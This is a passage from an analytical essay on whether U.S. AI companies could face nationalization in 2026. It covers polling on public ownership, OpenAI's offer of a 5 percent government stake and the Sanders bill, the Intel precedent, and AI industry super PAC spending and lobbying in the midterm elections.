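The evidence on full ownership is much thinner. The People's Policy Project, a left-wing think tank that supports public ownership, commissioned a poll from the Center for Strategic Politics. A supermajority of Democratic voters wanted public ownership and operation of health care and the electrical grid, and a slight majority wanted it for railroads. For AI, the think tank says only that supporters of public ownership far outnumbered opponents, which suggests that less than half were in favor. Support among all voters is presumably lower.

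### From dislike to public ownership

Americans dislike several industries that Congress has left in private hands. In Verasight's survey, 37 percent of adults thought AI companies do more harm than good, while 27 percent thought they do more good than harm. The share who saw more harm than good was 40 percent for oil and gas companies, 51 percent for social media companies and 75 percent for tobacco companies. Tobacco companies have faced taxes, lawsuits and advertising bans, but no serious attempt at nationalization.

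Few voters have ranked AI among their main concerns. Blue Rose Research (2026) found that it came 29th of 39 issues in importance in January 2026, though it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. In Puck's *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,012 likely voters taken on June 11–14, 1 percent called AI the country's biggest problem and 4 percent placed it first or second. If Culpepper is right that business loses power when voters pay attention, the companies were still fairly safe from public pressure that summer.

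By November AI had become more prominent, mainly through data centers. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports an exit poll in which data centers were a major factor for over half of midterm voters, though not the most important issue. Large majorities opposed a data center in their community, and most of these opponents voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed a local data center, but they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, so it's doubtful that many would leave their party over who owns AI.

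Public ownership wouldn't answer this complaint, because a publicly owned data center uses as much electricity and makes as much noise as a private one. Many voters also don't want to stop construction altogether. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,000 registered voters. Building data centers while protecting consumers and making technology companies pay their share had net support of 44 points, compared with 4 points for slowing or stopping construction.

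These results fit a demand for control better than a demand for ownership. In the Verasight survey, letting the government block dangerous systems was 12 to 17 points more popular than the stock transfer, and both were forced-choice questions. People can want both, as Sanders does. But the two could conflict, because the Sanders fund would pay citizens more when AI companies earn more, giving voters who want less AI a financial reason to support its growth.

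Voters who are angry at AI companies may also distrust the government that would take them over. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that in 2026, 52 percent of voters saw Big Tech as a greater threat to the country's future than big government, while 47 percent said the opposite. The share more worried about technology companies was up from 35 percent in 2019, but voters were still almost evenly split. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favors regulation, collects polls in which voters trust states over the federal government to regulate AI by more than three to one. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and nationalization would give his administration, or the next one, much more power over it.

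None of these polls made people choose between less AI and publicly owned AI, so nobody knows how many angry voters would accept public ownership as a substitute for less AI. On the present evidence, anger alone is much more likely to produce permits, bans and local refusals than a state takeover. Anger could still matter a great deal if a president already wanted a stake in the companies. Polls like Verasight's suggest that such a president could take one without much initial opposition from voters, and the companies would have to create that opposition themselves.

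## The view that companies will offer a share rather than fight

A company that expects the government to want a stake can offer a small one, with few or no votes, instead of fighting. The company hopes that fewer politicians will then support taking a large stake. OpenAI was proposing something like this more than a year before Sanders introduced his bill.

### What a small share could buy

Suppose a company is worth $852 billion, the valuation The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* gives for OpenAI, and its owners think there is a 20 percent chance that the government will take half of it without compensation. Their expected loss is 20 percent of $426 billion, or $85.2 billion.

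They could instead give the government 5 percent now, in nonvoting shares, at a guaranteed cost of $42.6 billion. If the government later took half anyway and counted the 5 percent toward it, the owners would lose another $383.4 billion. Whether the gift makes sense depends on how it changes the risk of that later seizure.

| What the owners do | Chance of later losing half | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
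| Give nothing | 20% | $85.2 billion |
| Give 5%, which satisfies most of the demand | 5% | $61.8 billion |
| Give 5%, which changes nothing | 20% | $119.3 billion |
| Give 5%, which encourages further demands | 30% | $157.6 billion |

To break even, the gift has to cut the risk from 20 percent to about 11 percent. In general, if giving up a fraction s lowers the chance of losing a fraction S from p to q, the gift pays for itself when pS > s + q(S − s). In this example, a 5 percent gift can't pay for itself if the original risk is below 10 percent, even if it removes the risk completely. A 1 percent gift could pay for itself at any risk above 2 percent. Supporters of the idea in the industry have discussed stakes of 1 to 5 percent, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026).

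The example assumes, above all, that a concession can satisfy the demand for public ownership instead of encouraging more of it. It also assumes that the government will keep its side of the bargain, though no Congress can stop a later one from taking more. Finally, it counts only money, but owners who lost half their votes would also lose much of their control, which makes a gift of non-voting shares somewhat more attractive than it appears in the table.

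A 20 percent risk looks high for a bill with one sponsor. If the true figure is below 10 percent, OpenAI would be overpaying for protection against Sanders, so it probably hopes to get something else too, most obviously goodwill from an administration that can already interfere with its products. News of the 5 percent offer came days after Washington delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*.

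Rivals could also free-ride. If OpenAI alone gave up shares and Congress lost interest in public ownership, OpenAI's rivals would get the same protection without giving up any. OpenAI addresses this in its plan by asking every leading American developer to give 5 percent.

### OpenAI's offer

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first pitched the idea to the administration in early 2025, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Trump had already shown interest in public investment funds, signing an executive order that February that called for a US sovereign wealth fund. Altman's pitch came before the Sanders bill, so the offer can't have begun as a reply to it, though it may have become one.

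Early in 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Altman said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that nationalization didn't seem very likely on the current path. In *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, Wilkins also quotes the journalist Casey Newton, who suggested that an agreement between OpenAI and the government, if other companies joined it, might "release the pressure on the industry overall". Newton was referring to protections for Americans, but the same reasoning applies to offering shares.

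OpenAI made its public proposal on April 6 in a 13-page paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. It suggested a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". The fund could hold shares in AI companies and in other businesses that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens, but the proposal does not offer them votes or board seats. It leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out together where the fund's first assets would come from. Gardels quotes the passage on the fund at length in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*.

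In 2021 Altman proposed taxing companies above a certain size at 2.5 percent of their market value every year, payable in shares to a fund. If the fund never sold any, it would own about 5 percent of each company after two years, 22 percent after ten, and half after a little over 27. The 2026 offer of a single 5 percent transfer is far smaller, and a company could make it without any continuing obligation.

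Critics doubted OpenAI's motives from the start. Some called the paper a cover for "regulatory nihilism", according to the headline of Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026). Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, noted that it appeared while the company faced growing competition and was preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI did offer research grants of up to $100,000 on its web page about the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), where it also called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and said it had received more than 400 responses by June 9.

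Sanders announced his plan at the start of June, and on June 3 Altman met him in his Senate office at Altman's request. *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting about the public ownership* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that Altman told Sanders he too wanted the public to own part of the AI companies. He said he couldn't support a 50 percent share but wanted to work together on the general idea. Sanders's spokesman said Altman "did not commit to any" of the senator's main points, which included giving the public enough shares to have decision-making power.

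Trump was easier to interest. Two days later he told reporters on Air Force One that a public stake "almost becomes a partnership with the American public", and that executives from the leading companies would probably visit the White House the following week to discuss it. He also gave a political reason, saying that if Americans benefited from AI's success, "they're going to like it better" (Semafor, *Inside Altman's pitch on government AI stake*). Vice President JD Vance said that Trump preferred giving people equity to giving them cash.

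Under the proposal as it stood in July, each leading developer would put 5 percent of its shares into a common fund resembling the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a dividend. Altman had reportedly negotiated with Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, but The Decoder still described the talks as "conceptual". Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would take part.

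No agreement was publicly known by early December 2026, and the last detailed reports of the talks date from July. That is a weak result for OpenAI, which had been making the offer for over a year to a president who liked it. But the company had given up nothing so far, and no one had taken a share of it by force.

### What Anthropic and xAI have offered

Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake as of July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). The two were on bad terms. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the Pentagon use it without certain safeguards.

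In a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out what the company would accept. Outside experts would have to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could block a model only if it posed unacceptable risks in one of these areas, with safeguards against political favoritism. Amodei compares this to how the United States regulates aircraft. He adds that taxes on AI companies or capital gains could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers.

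The essay doesn't discuss a government stake or nationalization, so it's hard to say how Anthropic would respond to a serious demand for shares. But Amodei worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies", which is a reason to resist making the regulator an owner. Anthropic is offering concessions on regulation and tax, but no equity. They would give the government more power over its products than OpenAI's fund would. They would help Anthropic avoid nationalization only if the people asking for public ownership mainly want safety or income and would accept another way of getting them.

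xAI's position is much less clear. Trump named the company as one in which the government might take a stake. When Karp warned that the industry was inviting nationalization by threatening white-collar jobs and refusing to help the military, Musk replied "Good point" on social media. That suggests he takes the danger seriously, but not that he would give up shares to reduce it.

### The Intel deal as a model

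The government's stake in Intel is the closest precedent for a small public share in a large technology company. The government paid for it in August 2025 with subsidies Intel had already won but not yet received. The shares are ordinary ones that carry votes, but the government agreed to vote them with Intel's board on most matters, and it got no board seat or special right to information. Forkast's *The 5% Gambit* describes the holding as "passive, non-voting", which is roughly right in effect but not literally accurate.

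The government did get a warrant, which lets it buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share if the company stops owning at least 51 percent of its chip-manufacturing business. If Intel's share price is well above $20, giving up that majority would dilute its other shareholders. So even this mostly passive deal gives the government some influence over one decision it cares about.

The deal also fits the bargaining logic. Earlier that month Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. Trump dropped the demand after meeting Tan, who kept his job, and they reached the deal less than two weeks later. But Intel was struggling and wanted the cash, whereas OpenAI would donate its shares.

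A similar stake in OpenAI would carry even less power. Forkast notes that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of the company and can appoint and remove all its directors. A government with 5 percent couldn't choose any of them, even if its shares carried ordinary votes. Axios reports that the shares might instead go into Trump accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. That would spread the shares among millions of families, and perhaps no official could vote them together.

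### Control without ownership

The government can also gain power over the companies by means other than ownership, and these may matter more. In a 2024 article for Convergence Analysis, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke predicted that the government would mostly rely on such means. They use the term "soft nationalization" for a gradual growth of state control without a full transfer of ownership.

Some of the measures they list are fairly mild, such as placing permanent government representatives inside a laboratory. Others would require federal approval for large training runs, security clearances for researchers, or government seats on the board. The government could also buy shares, from a minority stake of 10 to 25 percent up to a full purchase. In one of their scenarios, China makes a breakthrough in autonomous weapons, and the United States requires clearances, limits the sharing of research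 and appoints government directors, but leaves the companies in private hands.

The term is very broad. Defense suppliers have long accepted contracts and security clearances, but few people would call them nationalized. A partial measure counts as nationalization only when it lets officials make the company's main decisions. A permit to train models might do that if officials could refuse it for any reason, but the test for four named dangers that Amodei proposes would not.

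Still, Cheng and Katzke identify a weakness in offering shares. OpenAI could give away 5 percent, defeat every bill to take more, and still lose control through permits and security rules. The US government, for example, delayed GPT-5.6 without owning any of OpenAI.

### Whether a stake would protect the companies

One reading is that a passive stake turns the state into an ally. An administration deciding whether to hold back an OpenAI model would know that a delay might lower the value of its own shares. According to Quartz, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, thinks a stake would give the government a strong incentive to go easy on safety rules and to rescue the companies if they got into trouble. In November 2025 she had asked White House officials to promise that they wouldn't bail out OpenAI or its competitors.

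The financial incentive is smaller than this suggests. Federal corporate tax already takes 21 percent of a company's taxable profits, so the government has a larger interest in OpenAI's future earnings than a 5 percent stake would add. The stake would also do little for voters. If $42.6 billion in shares returned 5 percent a year, each American would receive about $6 a year, compared with the $1,000 that Alaska's fund paid each eligible resident in 2025. Contributions from every laboratory would raise the national payment, but probably not enough to make many people defend the companies. The president might be more inclined to defend them if he had negotiated and announced the deal himself.

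The other reading is that a small stake makes a larger one easier. Altman has already accepted that the public should own part of the AI companies, so he is left arguing with Sanders about the percentage. American Action Forum thinks a first stake would require Congress to pass laws. Once those laws existed, a later Congress could raise the stake from 5 percent to 20. A rescue could also lead to a larger stake. The government ended up owning about 60 percent of General Motors after rescuing it in 2009.

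Some supporters of public ownership clearly won't settle for a small share. *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, argues for going beyond even Sanders's 50 percent. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, on Schneier on Security, argues for taking over both companies if investors abandon them. These articles show that OpenAI's offer hasn't satisfied everyone, but they aren't evidence that it encouraged anyone, since the writers may have held these views all along.

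Sanders rejects the terms of the exchange. He wrote in the New York Times that he wants the public to be able to "block decisions that hurt our citizens", and a share without votes would pay the public but give it no power to block anything, however large the dividend. A company could meet part of his demand by accepting Amodei's rules on dangerous models, but those rules wouldn't let the public stop a product that was safe by Amodei's standard but put a million people out of work.

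But OpenAI only needs to satisfy enough of the people who might otherwise join Sanders, and above all the president. A partnership that Trump could present as his own achievement might well do that while he is in office, but it would not bind his successor or Congress.

The more immediate danger for OpenAI is that its plan may require a law. If the next Congress took up a bill to create the fund, Sanders and his allies could try to add voting rights or a larger public stake. Even if Trump vetoed the bill, OpenAI would have spent two years asking for a public stake and given its opponents a bill to amend.

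## What election spending by the AI industry bought in 2026

AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and political nonprofits ahead of the 2026 congressional elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped pay for this more traditional defense while Sam Altman was offering the government shares in the company. The spending was the industry's first large attempt to reward and punish politicians. Nearly all of it concerned regulation, so we can use it to judge how well election spending works, but it provides little direct evidence about nationalization.

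### Who paid, and for what

The largest network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page on Molly White's spending tracker. The network passes most of its money to two other super PACs, Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. Late in the campaign it added a third, Building the Future, to help candidates who favor data centers. It also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't name its donors.

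When it launched, the network promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority", or slow the spread of AI's benefits (Fortune, 2025). Its main practical aim is a single federal AI law that would override state laws.

Public First, the main rival network, wants stricter rules. It also has one super PAC for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that the money not be used on elections. The nonprofit still gave about $23 million to the two super PACs, based on figures in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). The $23 million could have come from other donors, since the nonprofit said it had raised $80 million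 by the end of June (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, Axios, 2026).

Meta has at least four super PACs of its own, with more than $65 million, according to The Reform Compass' *Paying for Power*. Two, the American Technology Excellence Project and a California group, held almost all the money and were dormant in June. By then Meta's groups had spent only $1.9 million, through a committee for Texas state races and another in Illinois, according to the tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. State legislators can pass AI laws that Meta dislikes, but they don't decide whether Congress takes the company's shares.

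Several smaller groups also spent money on the elections. Alliance for a Better Future supported Republicans friendly to AI. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together attacked candidates they considered too close to the industry. Guardrails Alliance draws money from AI workers and teachers' unions, and Democratic organizers lead Tomorrow Together.

An ad in Kansas seems to be the closest any of these groups came to campaigning on public ownership. In it, Alliance for a Better Future warned voters that politicians like Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would try to regulate AI "for their benefit", according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). But the ad was about regulation, and the industry spent just $81,000 on the race.

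The silence came about because the Sanders bill arrived after many of the primaries and its only sponsor isn't up for election until 2030, which left the industry with nobody to campaign against.

### Money raised and money spent

News reports often combine AI money with cryptocurrency money, or count money a group has raised as money it has spent. The table separates these amounts. The spending figures for the two AI networks are from early December. They should be close to final because super PACs have to report large ad purchases within a day or two, although the full reports on the last weeks of the campaign were not due until December 3.

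| Network | Industry | Raised | Spent for or against candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | AI | About $76 million by its super PACs | $37.6 million |
| Public First | AI | $80 million by its nonprofit, by its own account | $26.4 million |
| Meta's super PACs | AI | Over $65 million | $1.9 million by June |
| Fairshake | Crypto | $147.1 million | $154.5 million |

In April, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The tracker's total for its super PACs is $80.8 million, but this seems to count $5 million twice. NOTUS, a Washington news site, reported that Think Big's first $5.5 million included a $5 million transfer from Leading the Future. If the total is corrected to $75.8 million, the remaining $64 million or so would have to be money in Leading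 the Future's nonprofit or pledges that hadn't yet been paid.

Koltai cites election filings for a total of $125 million from Brockman, his wife, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. The network's super PACs can't have taken in anything like that much, because the money the network had spent, passed on or still held by late October added up to far less. Counting the founders' $50 million twice, once under their own names and once under their firm's, would explain the total.

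The spending figures are easier to reconcile. The two AI networks together spent $64 million, including $50.7 million in the primaries by Sledge's count. White's tracker showed $79 million from all AI super PACs as of early November, so smaller groups account for most of the $15 million difference. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) gives a total of only $72.3 million, but it uses filings up to November 6, and its figure for the industry's side is about $10 million below what Leading the Future alone had reported a month later. The final total is probably somewhat above $80 million. The often-quoted $250 million also includes about $170 million from crypto groups.

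Campaigns and outside groups spent more than $11 billion on political advertising in these elections. The AI industry and its opponents paid for less than 1 percent of it, so they could influence the elections only by choosing their races well.

### The crypto model

Leading the Future copied the structure of Fairshake, a super PAC network that the crypto industry started in 2023, and hired one of its strategists. Coinbase, Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz supply most of Fairshake's money. Fairshake raises a very large fund, publicizes it, supports friendly candidates in both parties and attacks a few opponents heavily enough that other politicians notice. Its best-known target was Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of crypto who lost in 2024. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said afterwards that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

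Fairshake's 2024 ads avoided mentioning crypto, as Fortune (2024) noted. Few voters cared about the subject, so the ads focused on issues they did care about. The AI groups do the same. Think Big told voters in Utah that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", and American Mission told voters in Texas that the Republican Chris Gober was a "MAGA warrior". The same donors paid for both ads. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that the ad for Gober came closest to discussing AI when it mentioned his support for technology investment to "defeat China".

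This makes it hard to read the results as a vote on AI policy. A voter who chose Gober for being a MAGA warrior expressed no opinion on AI or nationalization.

### Why win rates mislead

After the November election, a Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) divided the races by how close they had looked beforehand. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, and 10 of the 18 competitive races, which is about as many as picking at random would produce.

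By White's count, Fairshake won 84 of 92 races, or 91 percent. If it had lost all 18 competitive races, its win rate would still have been 80 percent. A group can therefore reach almost any win rate by giving small sums to candidates who would win anyway. These gifts may earn some gratitude but don't change who sits in Congress.

Win rates also count a $50,000 race the same as a $50 million one. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to supporting candidates who lost. Brown won a special election to return to the Senate even though crypto groups spent more than $64 million to defeat him, the most the industry has spent on any race.

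The AI groups' early victories were of the same kind. American Mission spent $747,550 on the Texas primary that Gober won with more than half the vote, which avoided a runoff. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* concluded that the race was never close. In the Illinois primaries later that month, where more candidates had a real chance, AI and crypto groups spent nearly $20 million and mostly lost (Brown 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries*). More than half of the money came from crypto groups, including $10.3 million spent against Juliana Stratton, who won the Democratic nomination for the Senate and then the seat.

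### What campaign advertising can do

Political scientists would have predicted some of this. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2018) combined the results of 49 field experiments, mostly on canvassing, phone calls and mail. Its best estimate was that campaigning had no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Most voters already know which party they prefer, and persuasion long before an election tends to wear off. But campaigns did seem to persuade people in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't rely on a party label.

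Later work on advertising is slightly more encouraging for donors. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments and found that an ad moved people's vote by less than one percentage point on average. John Sides, Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022) found that television advertising had larger effects in races for lower offices than in presidential races, presumably because voters know less about the candidates.

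So a super PAC gets the most for its money in a close primary between little-known candidates. By that standard, the AI networks were sensible to put most of their money into primaries, and more than a third of it into a single race.

### The race for New York's 12th District

The 12th District covers much of Manhattan and is so Democratic that the primary effectively picks its representative. The incumbent, Jerry Nadler, was retiring. Alex Bores, a state assembly member who once worked for Palantir, ran on having co-written the RAISE Act, one of the first state laws on the safety of advanced AI. Leading the Future made him its first major target.

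Think Big spent $8.16 million against Bores (Transformer, *Think Big*, 2026), while Public First's Democratic arm spent $15.03 million supporting him (Transformer, *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, 2026). Two smaller groups, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC, added more than $2.4 million in support. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who supports AI regulation, funded You Can Push Back, and staff at Anthropic and OpenAI helped fund Dream NYC. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, puts the final figures at $19 million for Bores and $8 million against.

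An earlier count, in Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary*, showed $5.5 million spent for Bores and $4.17 million against him. By the end of the campaign, his opponents had roughly doubled their spending and his supporters had more than tripled theirs.

Bores lost on June 23 to Micah Lasher, another state assembly member, who won with 39 percent of the vote. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came a distant third. Lasher told the "two big AI companies" in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from either, and promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores.

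The attacks may have decided the race. Bores lost by only a few thousand votes, so even a small effect could have been enough, and ads can persuade voters in this sort of election. But his supporters outspent his attackers by more than two to one. Lasher was also the favorite and had $10 million of help from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. When Axios asked Leading the Future about the result, its co-founder Josh Vlasto didn't claim credit for Bores's defeat and talked about backing candidates who support a national AI framework.

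Supporters of AI regulation say instead that the attacks helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that a backlash against them had lifted Bores to near victory. The attacks did make him famous, and he used them in his campaign. But they also drew $19 million in support of him, and that money may explain his strong finish even if there was no backlash from voters.

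It's also possible that the two sides' ads mostly canceled out, leaving Lasher with the lead he would have had anyway. During the campaign, each network gave Transformer a poll suggesting that its own ads were working, but the polls disagreed about who was ahead. If the people paying for the ads couldn't tell what effect they were having, we can't determine it from the result of one election.

Leading the Future spent over $8 million but ended up with a representative who wants similar laws to the man it opposed. Public First didn't get the victory it wanted either. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, said Public First had hoped to boast of electing "a vocal AI regulation champion".

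### The general election

After New York, Leading the Future became much more cautious. By October 26 it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Sledge found that just 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen thought the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centers. Caution would have made sense even without that dislike, because ads have little effect in a general election and the year was going badly for Republicans, who had received most of the network's support.

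The largest exception was the Senate race in South Carolina. The network backed the Republican, Darline Graham, and its new super PAC, Building the Future, spent its entire $2.51 million on her. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Press reports, such as *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), put the network's spending at $4.8 million, while the filings available by December showed $5.2 million, including spending on her primary runoff. Advertising a candidate's ties to data centers made little sense in 2026, but a super PAC's spending is public, so Andrews could have linked Graham to data centers whatever the ads said.

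Leading the Future also backed Republicans in competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina, and both lost. Outside safe seats, its one notable success was Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat on whom Think Big spent about $310,000. The Republican Senate candidates that Alliance for a Better Future supported in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas all lost.

Public First's results suggest that voters did not punish candidates for taking AI money. The network called for stricter AI rules whichever party it backed, but its Democrats won in California, Colorado, Ohio and Pennsylvania, while most of its Republicans lost, including Carlos De La Cruz in Texas, on whom it spent $1.49 million. In the Florida race it spent more than $850,000 supporting the Republican, Scott Singer, who lost to the industry's candidate. Party explains these results far better than AI policy does. Democrats gained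 more than 40 House seats, and super PACs on either side of the AI debate did well when they had backed Democrats.

The record of groups that attacked the industry's allies calls for as much caution as Fairshake's 74 for 74. Gage reports that all 11 candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together targeted in the general election lost. But nearly all were Republicans, and Gage warns that the groups' influence is hard to separate from the national swing.

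Local votes on data centers measure public opinion more clearly, because the ballot measures had no party labels. Voters went against the industry on 40 of 41 measures in ten states, with almost 20 of the measures in Ohio. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. These votes were about land, power and noise in particular places, and voters who reject a data center may have no opinion about who should own OpenAI. But the results show that the industry would start any local referendum from a weak position, and a national campaign about its ownership might not be much easier.

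### Whether legislators were deterred

Leading the Future spent money both to win seats and to warn other politicians that anyone who pushed AI rules without the industry's input would become a target. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that such spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". Bores warned that the attacks would frighten other lawmakers, Newsday reported in April or later that spring. Wilkins's *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists* quotes the advice that "in a lot of cases it is going to be easier to say nothing".

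Some legislators probably took that advice, but most of the visible cases point the other way. Lasher promised AI rules within hours of watching a colleague face $8 million in attacks for writing them. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's first major bill on advanced AI, won a seat in Congress. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. He publicly defied the White House and then won his race for the state Senate. In September, three months after Bores's defeat, Representative Greg Casar joined Sanders in proposing to ban superintelligence.

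Leading the Future also carried out its threat only once. It spent money on 50 races, but practically all its spending against candidates, $8.2 million, went against Bores. The rest of its money mostly supported candidates. In 2025, legislators had to guess what an AI super PAC might do to those who opposed it. By the end of 2026, they could see that it had attacked one person, at great cost, and then moved mostly to safe seats. White thinks Fairshake has lost much of its power to frighten Congress for a similar reason, now that Brown is back.

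Fear of the industry's election spending might work better against nationalization than against regulation. Bores had $19 million behind him because part of the AI industry agreed with him about regulation. A member of Congress who wanted to take half of every AI company's stock couldn't count on money from Anthropic's employees, who would lose half the value of their shares. That member might face Leading the Future's ads without a rich ally to fund a response. Unions and small donors might help, but they probably wouldn't match $8 million in one House primary.

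### Hostile attention

The spending did draw attention to the industry. Bores said after losing that it "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Organizers at Public First Action said the attacks on candidates who favor regulation had brought in donors, though a group raising money has an incentive to say so. Guardrails Alliance began partly in response to AI billionaires' spending and describes its goal as making AI money "politically toxic". Bot Mutiny also reported that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog group said broke disclosure rules.

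By October, Altman was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working. OpenAI had by then received much of the bad publicity, although the donations to Leading the Future came from the company's president and investors, not from the company itself.

It is unclear how much of the public's anger the super PACs caused. Data centers and fear of losing jobs would have made AI unpopular without them, and most of the ads never mentioned AI. The super PACs probably affected politicians and activists more than ordinary voters, by giving them a specific opponent to attack and a published list of its donors. This helps Sanders, who argues that the companies' owners have too much power over democracy and should therefore lose some of their shares. Spending tens of millions of dollars on elections is a poor response to that argument, especially when the spending fails.

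### Plans for 2028

None of the networks is giving up. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million and said it was committed to "a multi-cycle effort". Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who helped found Public First, said "we showed our might". Fairshake still had $67.4 million, according to Citation Needed's *FairShake*. According to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026), a Democratic group has also started working on how to address voters' concerns about AI before the 2028 presidential election.

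The industry could spend far more than it did in 2026. The owners in the earlier example, whose $852 billion company faced a 20 percent chance of losing half its stock, had an expected loss of $85.2 billion. One percent of that is $852 million, almost 23 times what Leading the Future spent on candidates. Owners who thought nationalization was a serious possibility would have good reason to spend that much, and we can't learn much from the 2026 results about what such a campaign would do. It would probably still have trouble beating a popular candidate in a general election. It might have a better chance of stopping a candidate who had promised to put half of OpenAI in public hands in a presidential primary, where party labels don't help voters choose.

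## Whether lobbying and access to officials protect better than elections

Public Citizen's *Big Tech Embraces Trump* records that Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. They gave the same amount to Leading the Future. The Constitution bars Trump from a third term, so the MAGA Inc. gift was probably meant more to gain his goodwill than to win votes, although the super PAC can also spend on congressional races. A president can change federal policy with a signature, while a new House member has one vote in 435. In 2025 the AI industry got much of what it wanted from the White House but not its main request from Congress. Almost all of these requests concerned regulation, chip exports and data centers, not who should own the companies.

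### How companies reach officials

Registered lobbyists do the routine work of meeting legislators and their staff, explaining how a bill would affect the company and often suggesting wording. Six large technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Trade associations lobby for many companies at once, so a company can support an unpopular position without putting its own name to it. These associations account for a small part of total lobbying spending. TechNet and NetChoice, two of the main technology associations, spent $500,000 between them that quarter.

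Few congressional offices employ anyone who has trained an AI model, so the companies' expertise is useful to them. Lobbyists present much of their work as educating these offices, according to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026). Companies also publish policy ideas, which politicians can use against them. The Sanders bill, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund as proof that industry leaders support the idea. It also credits Anthropic with proposing a fund to "shape the sector's behavior", which goes further than anything in Amodei's June essay.

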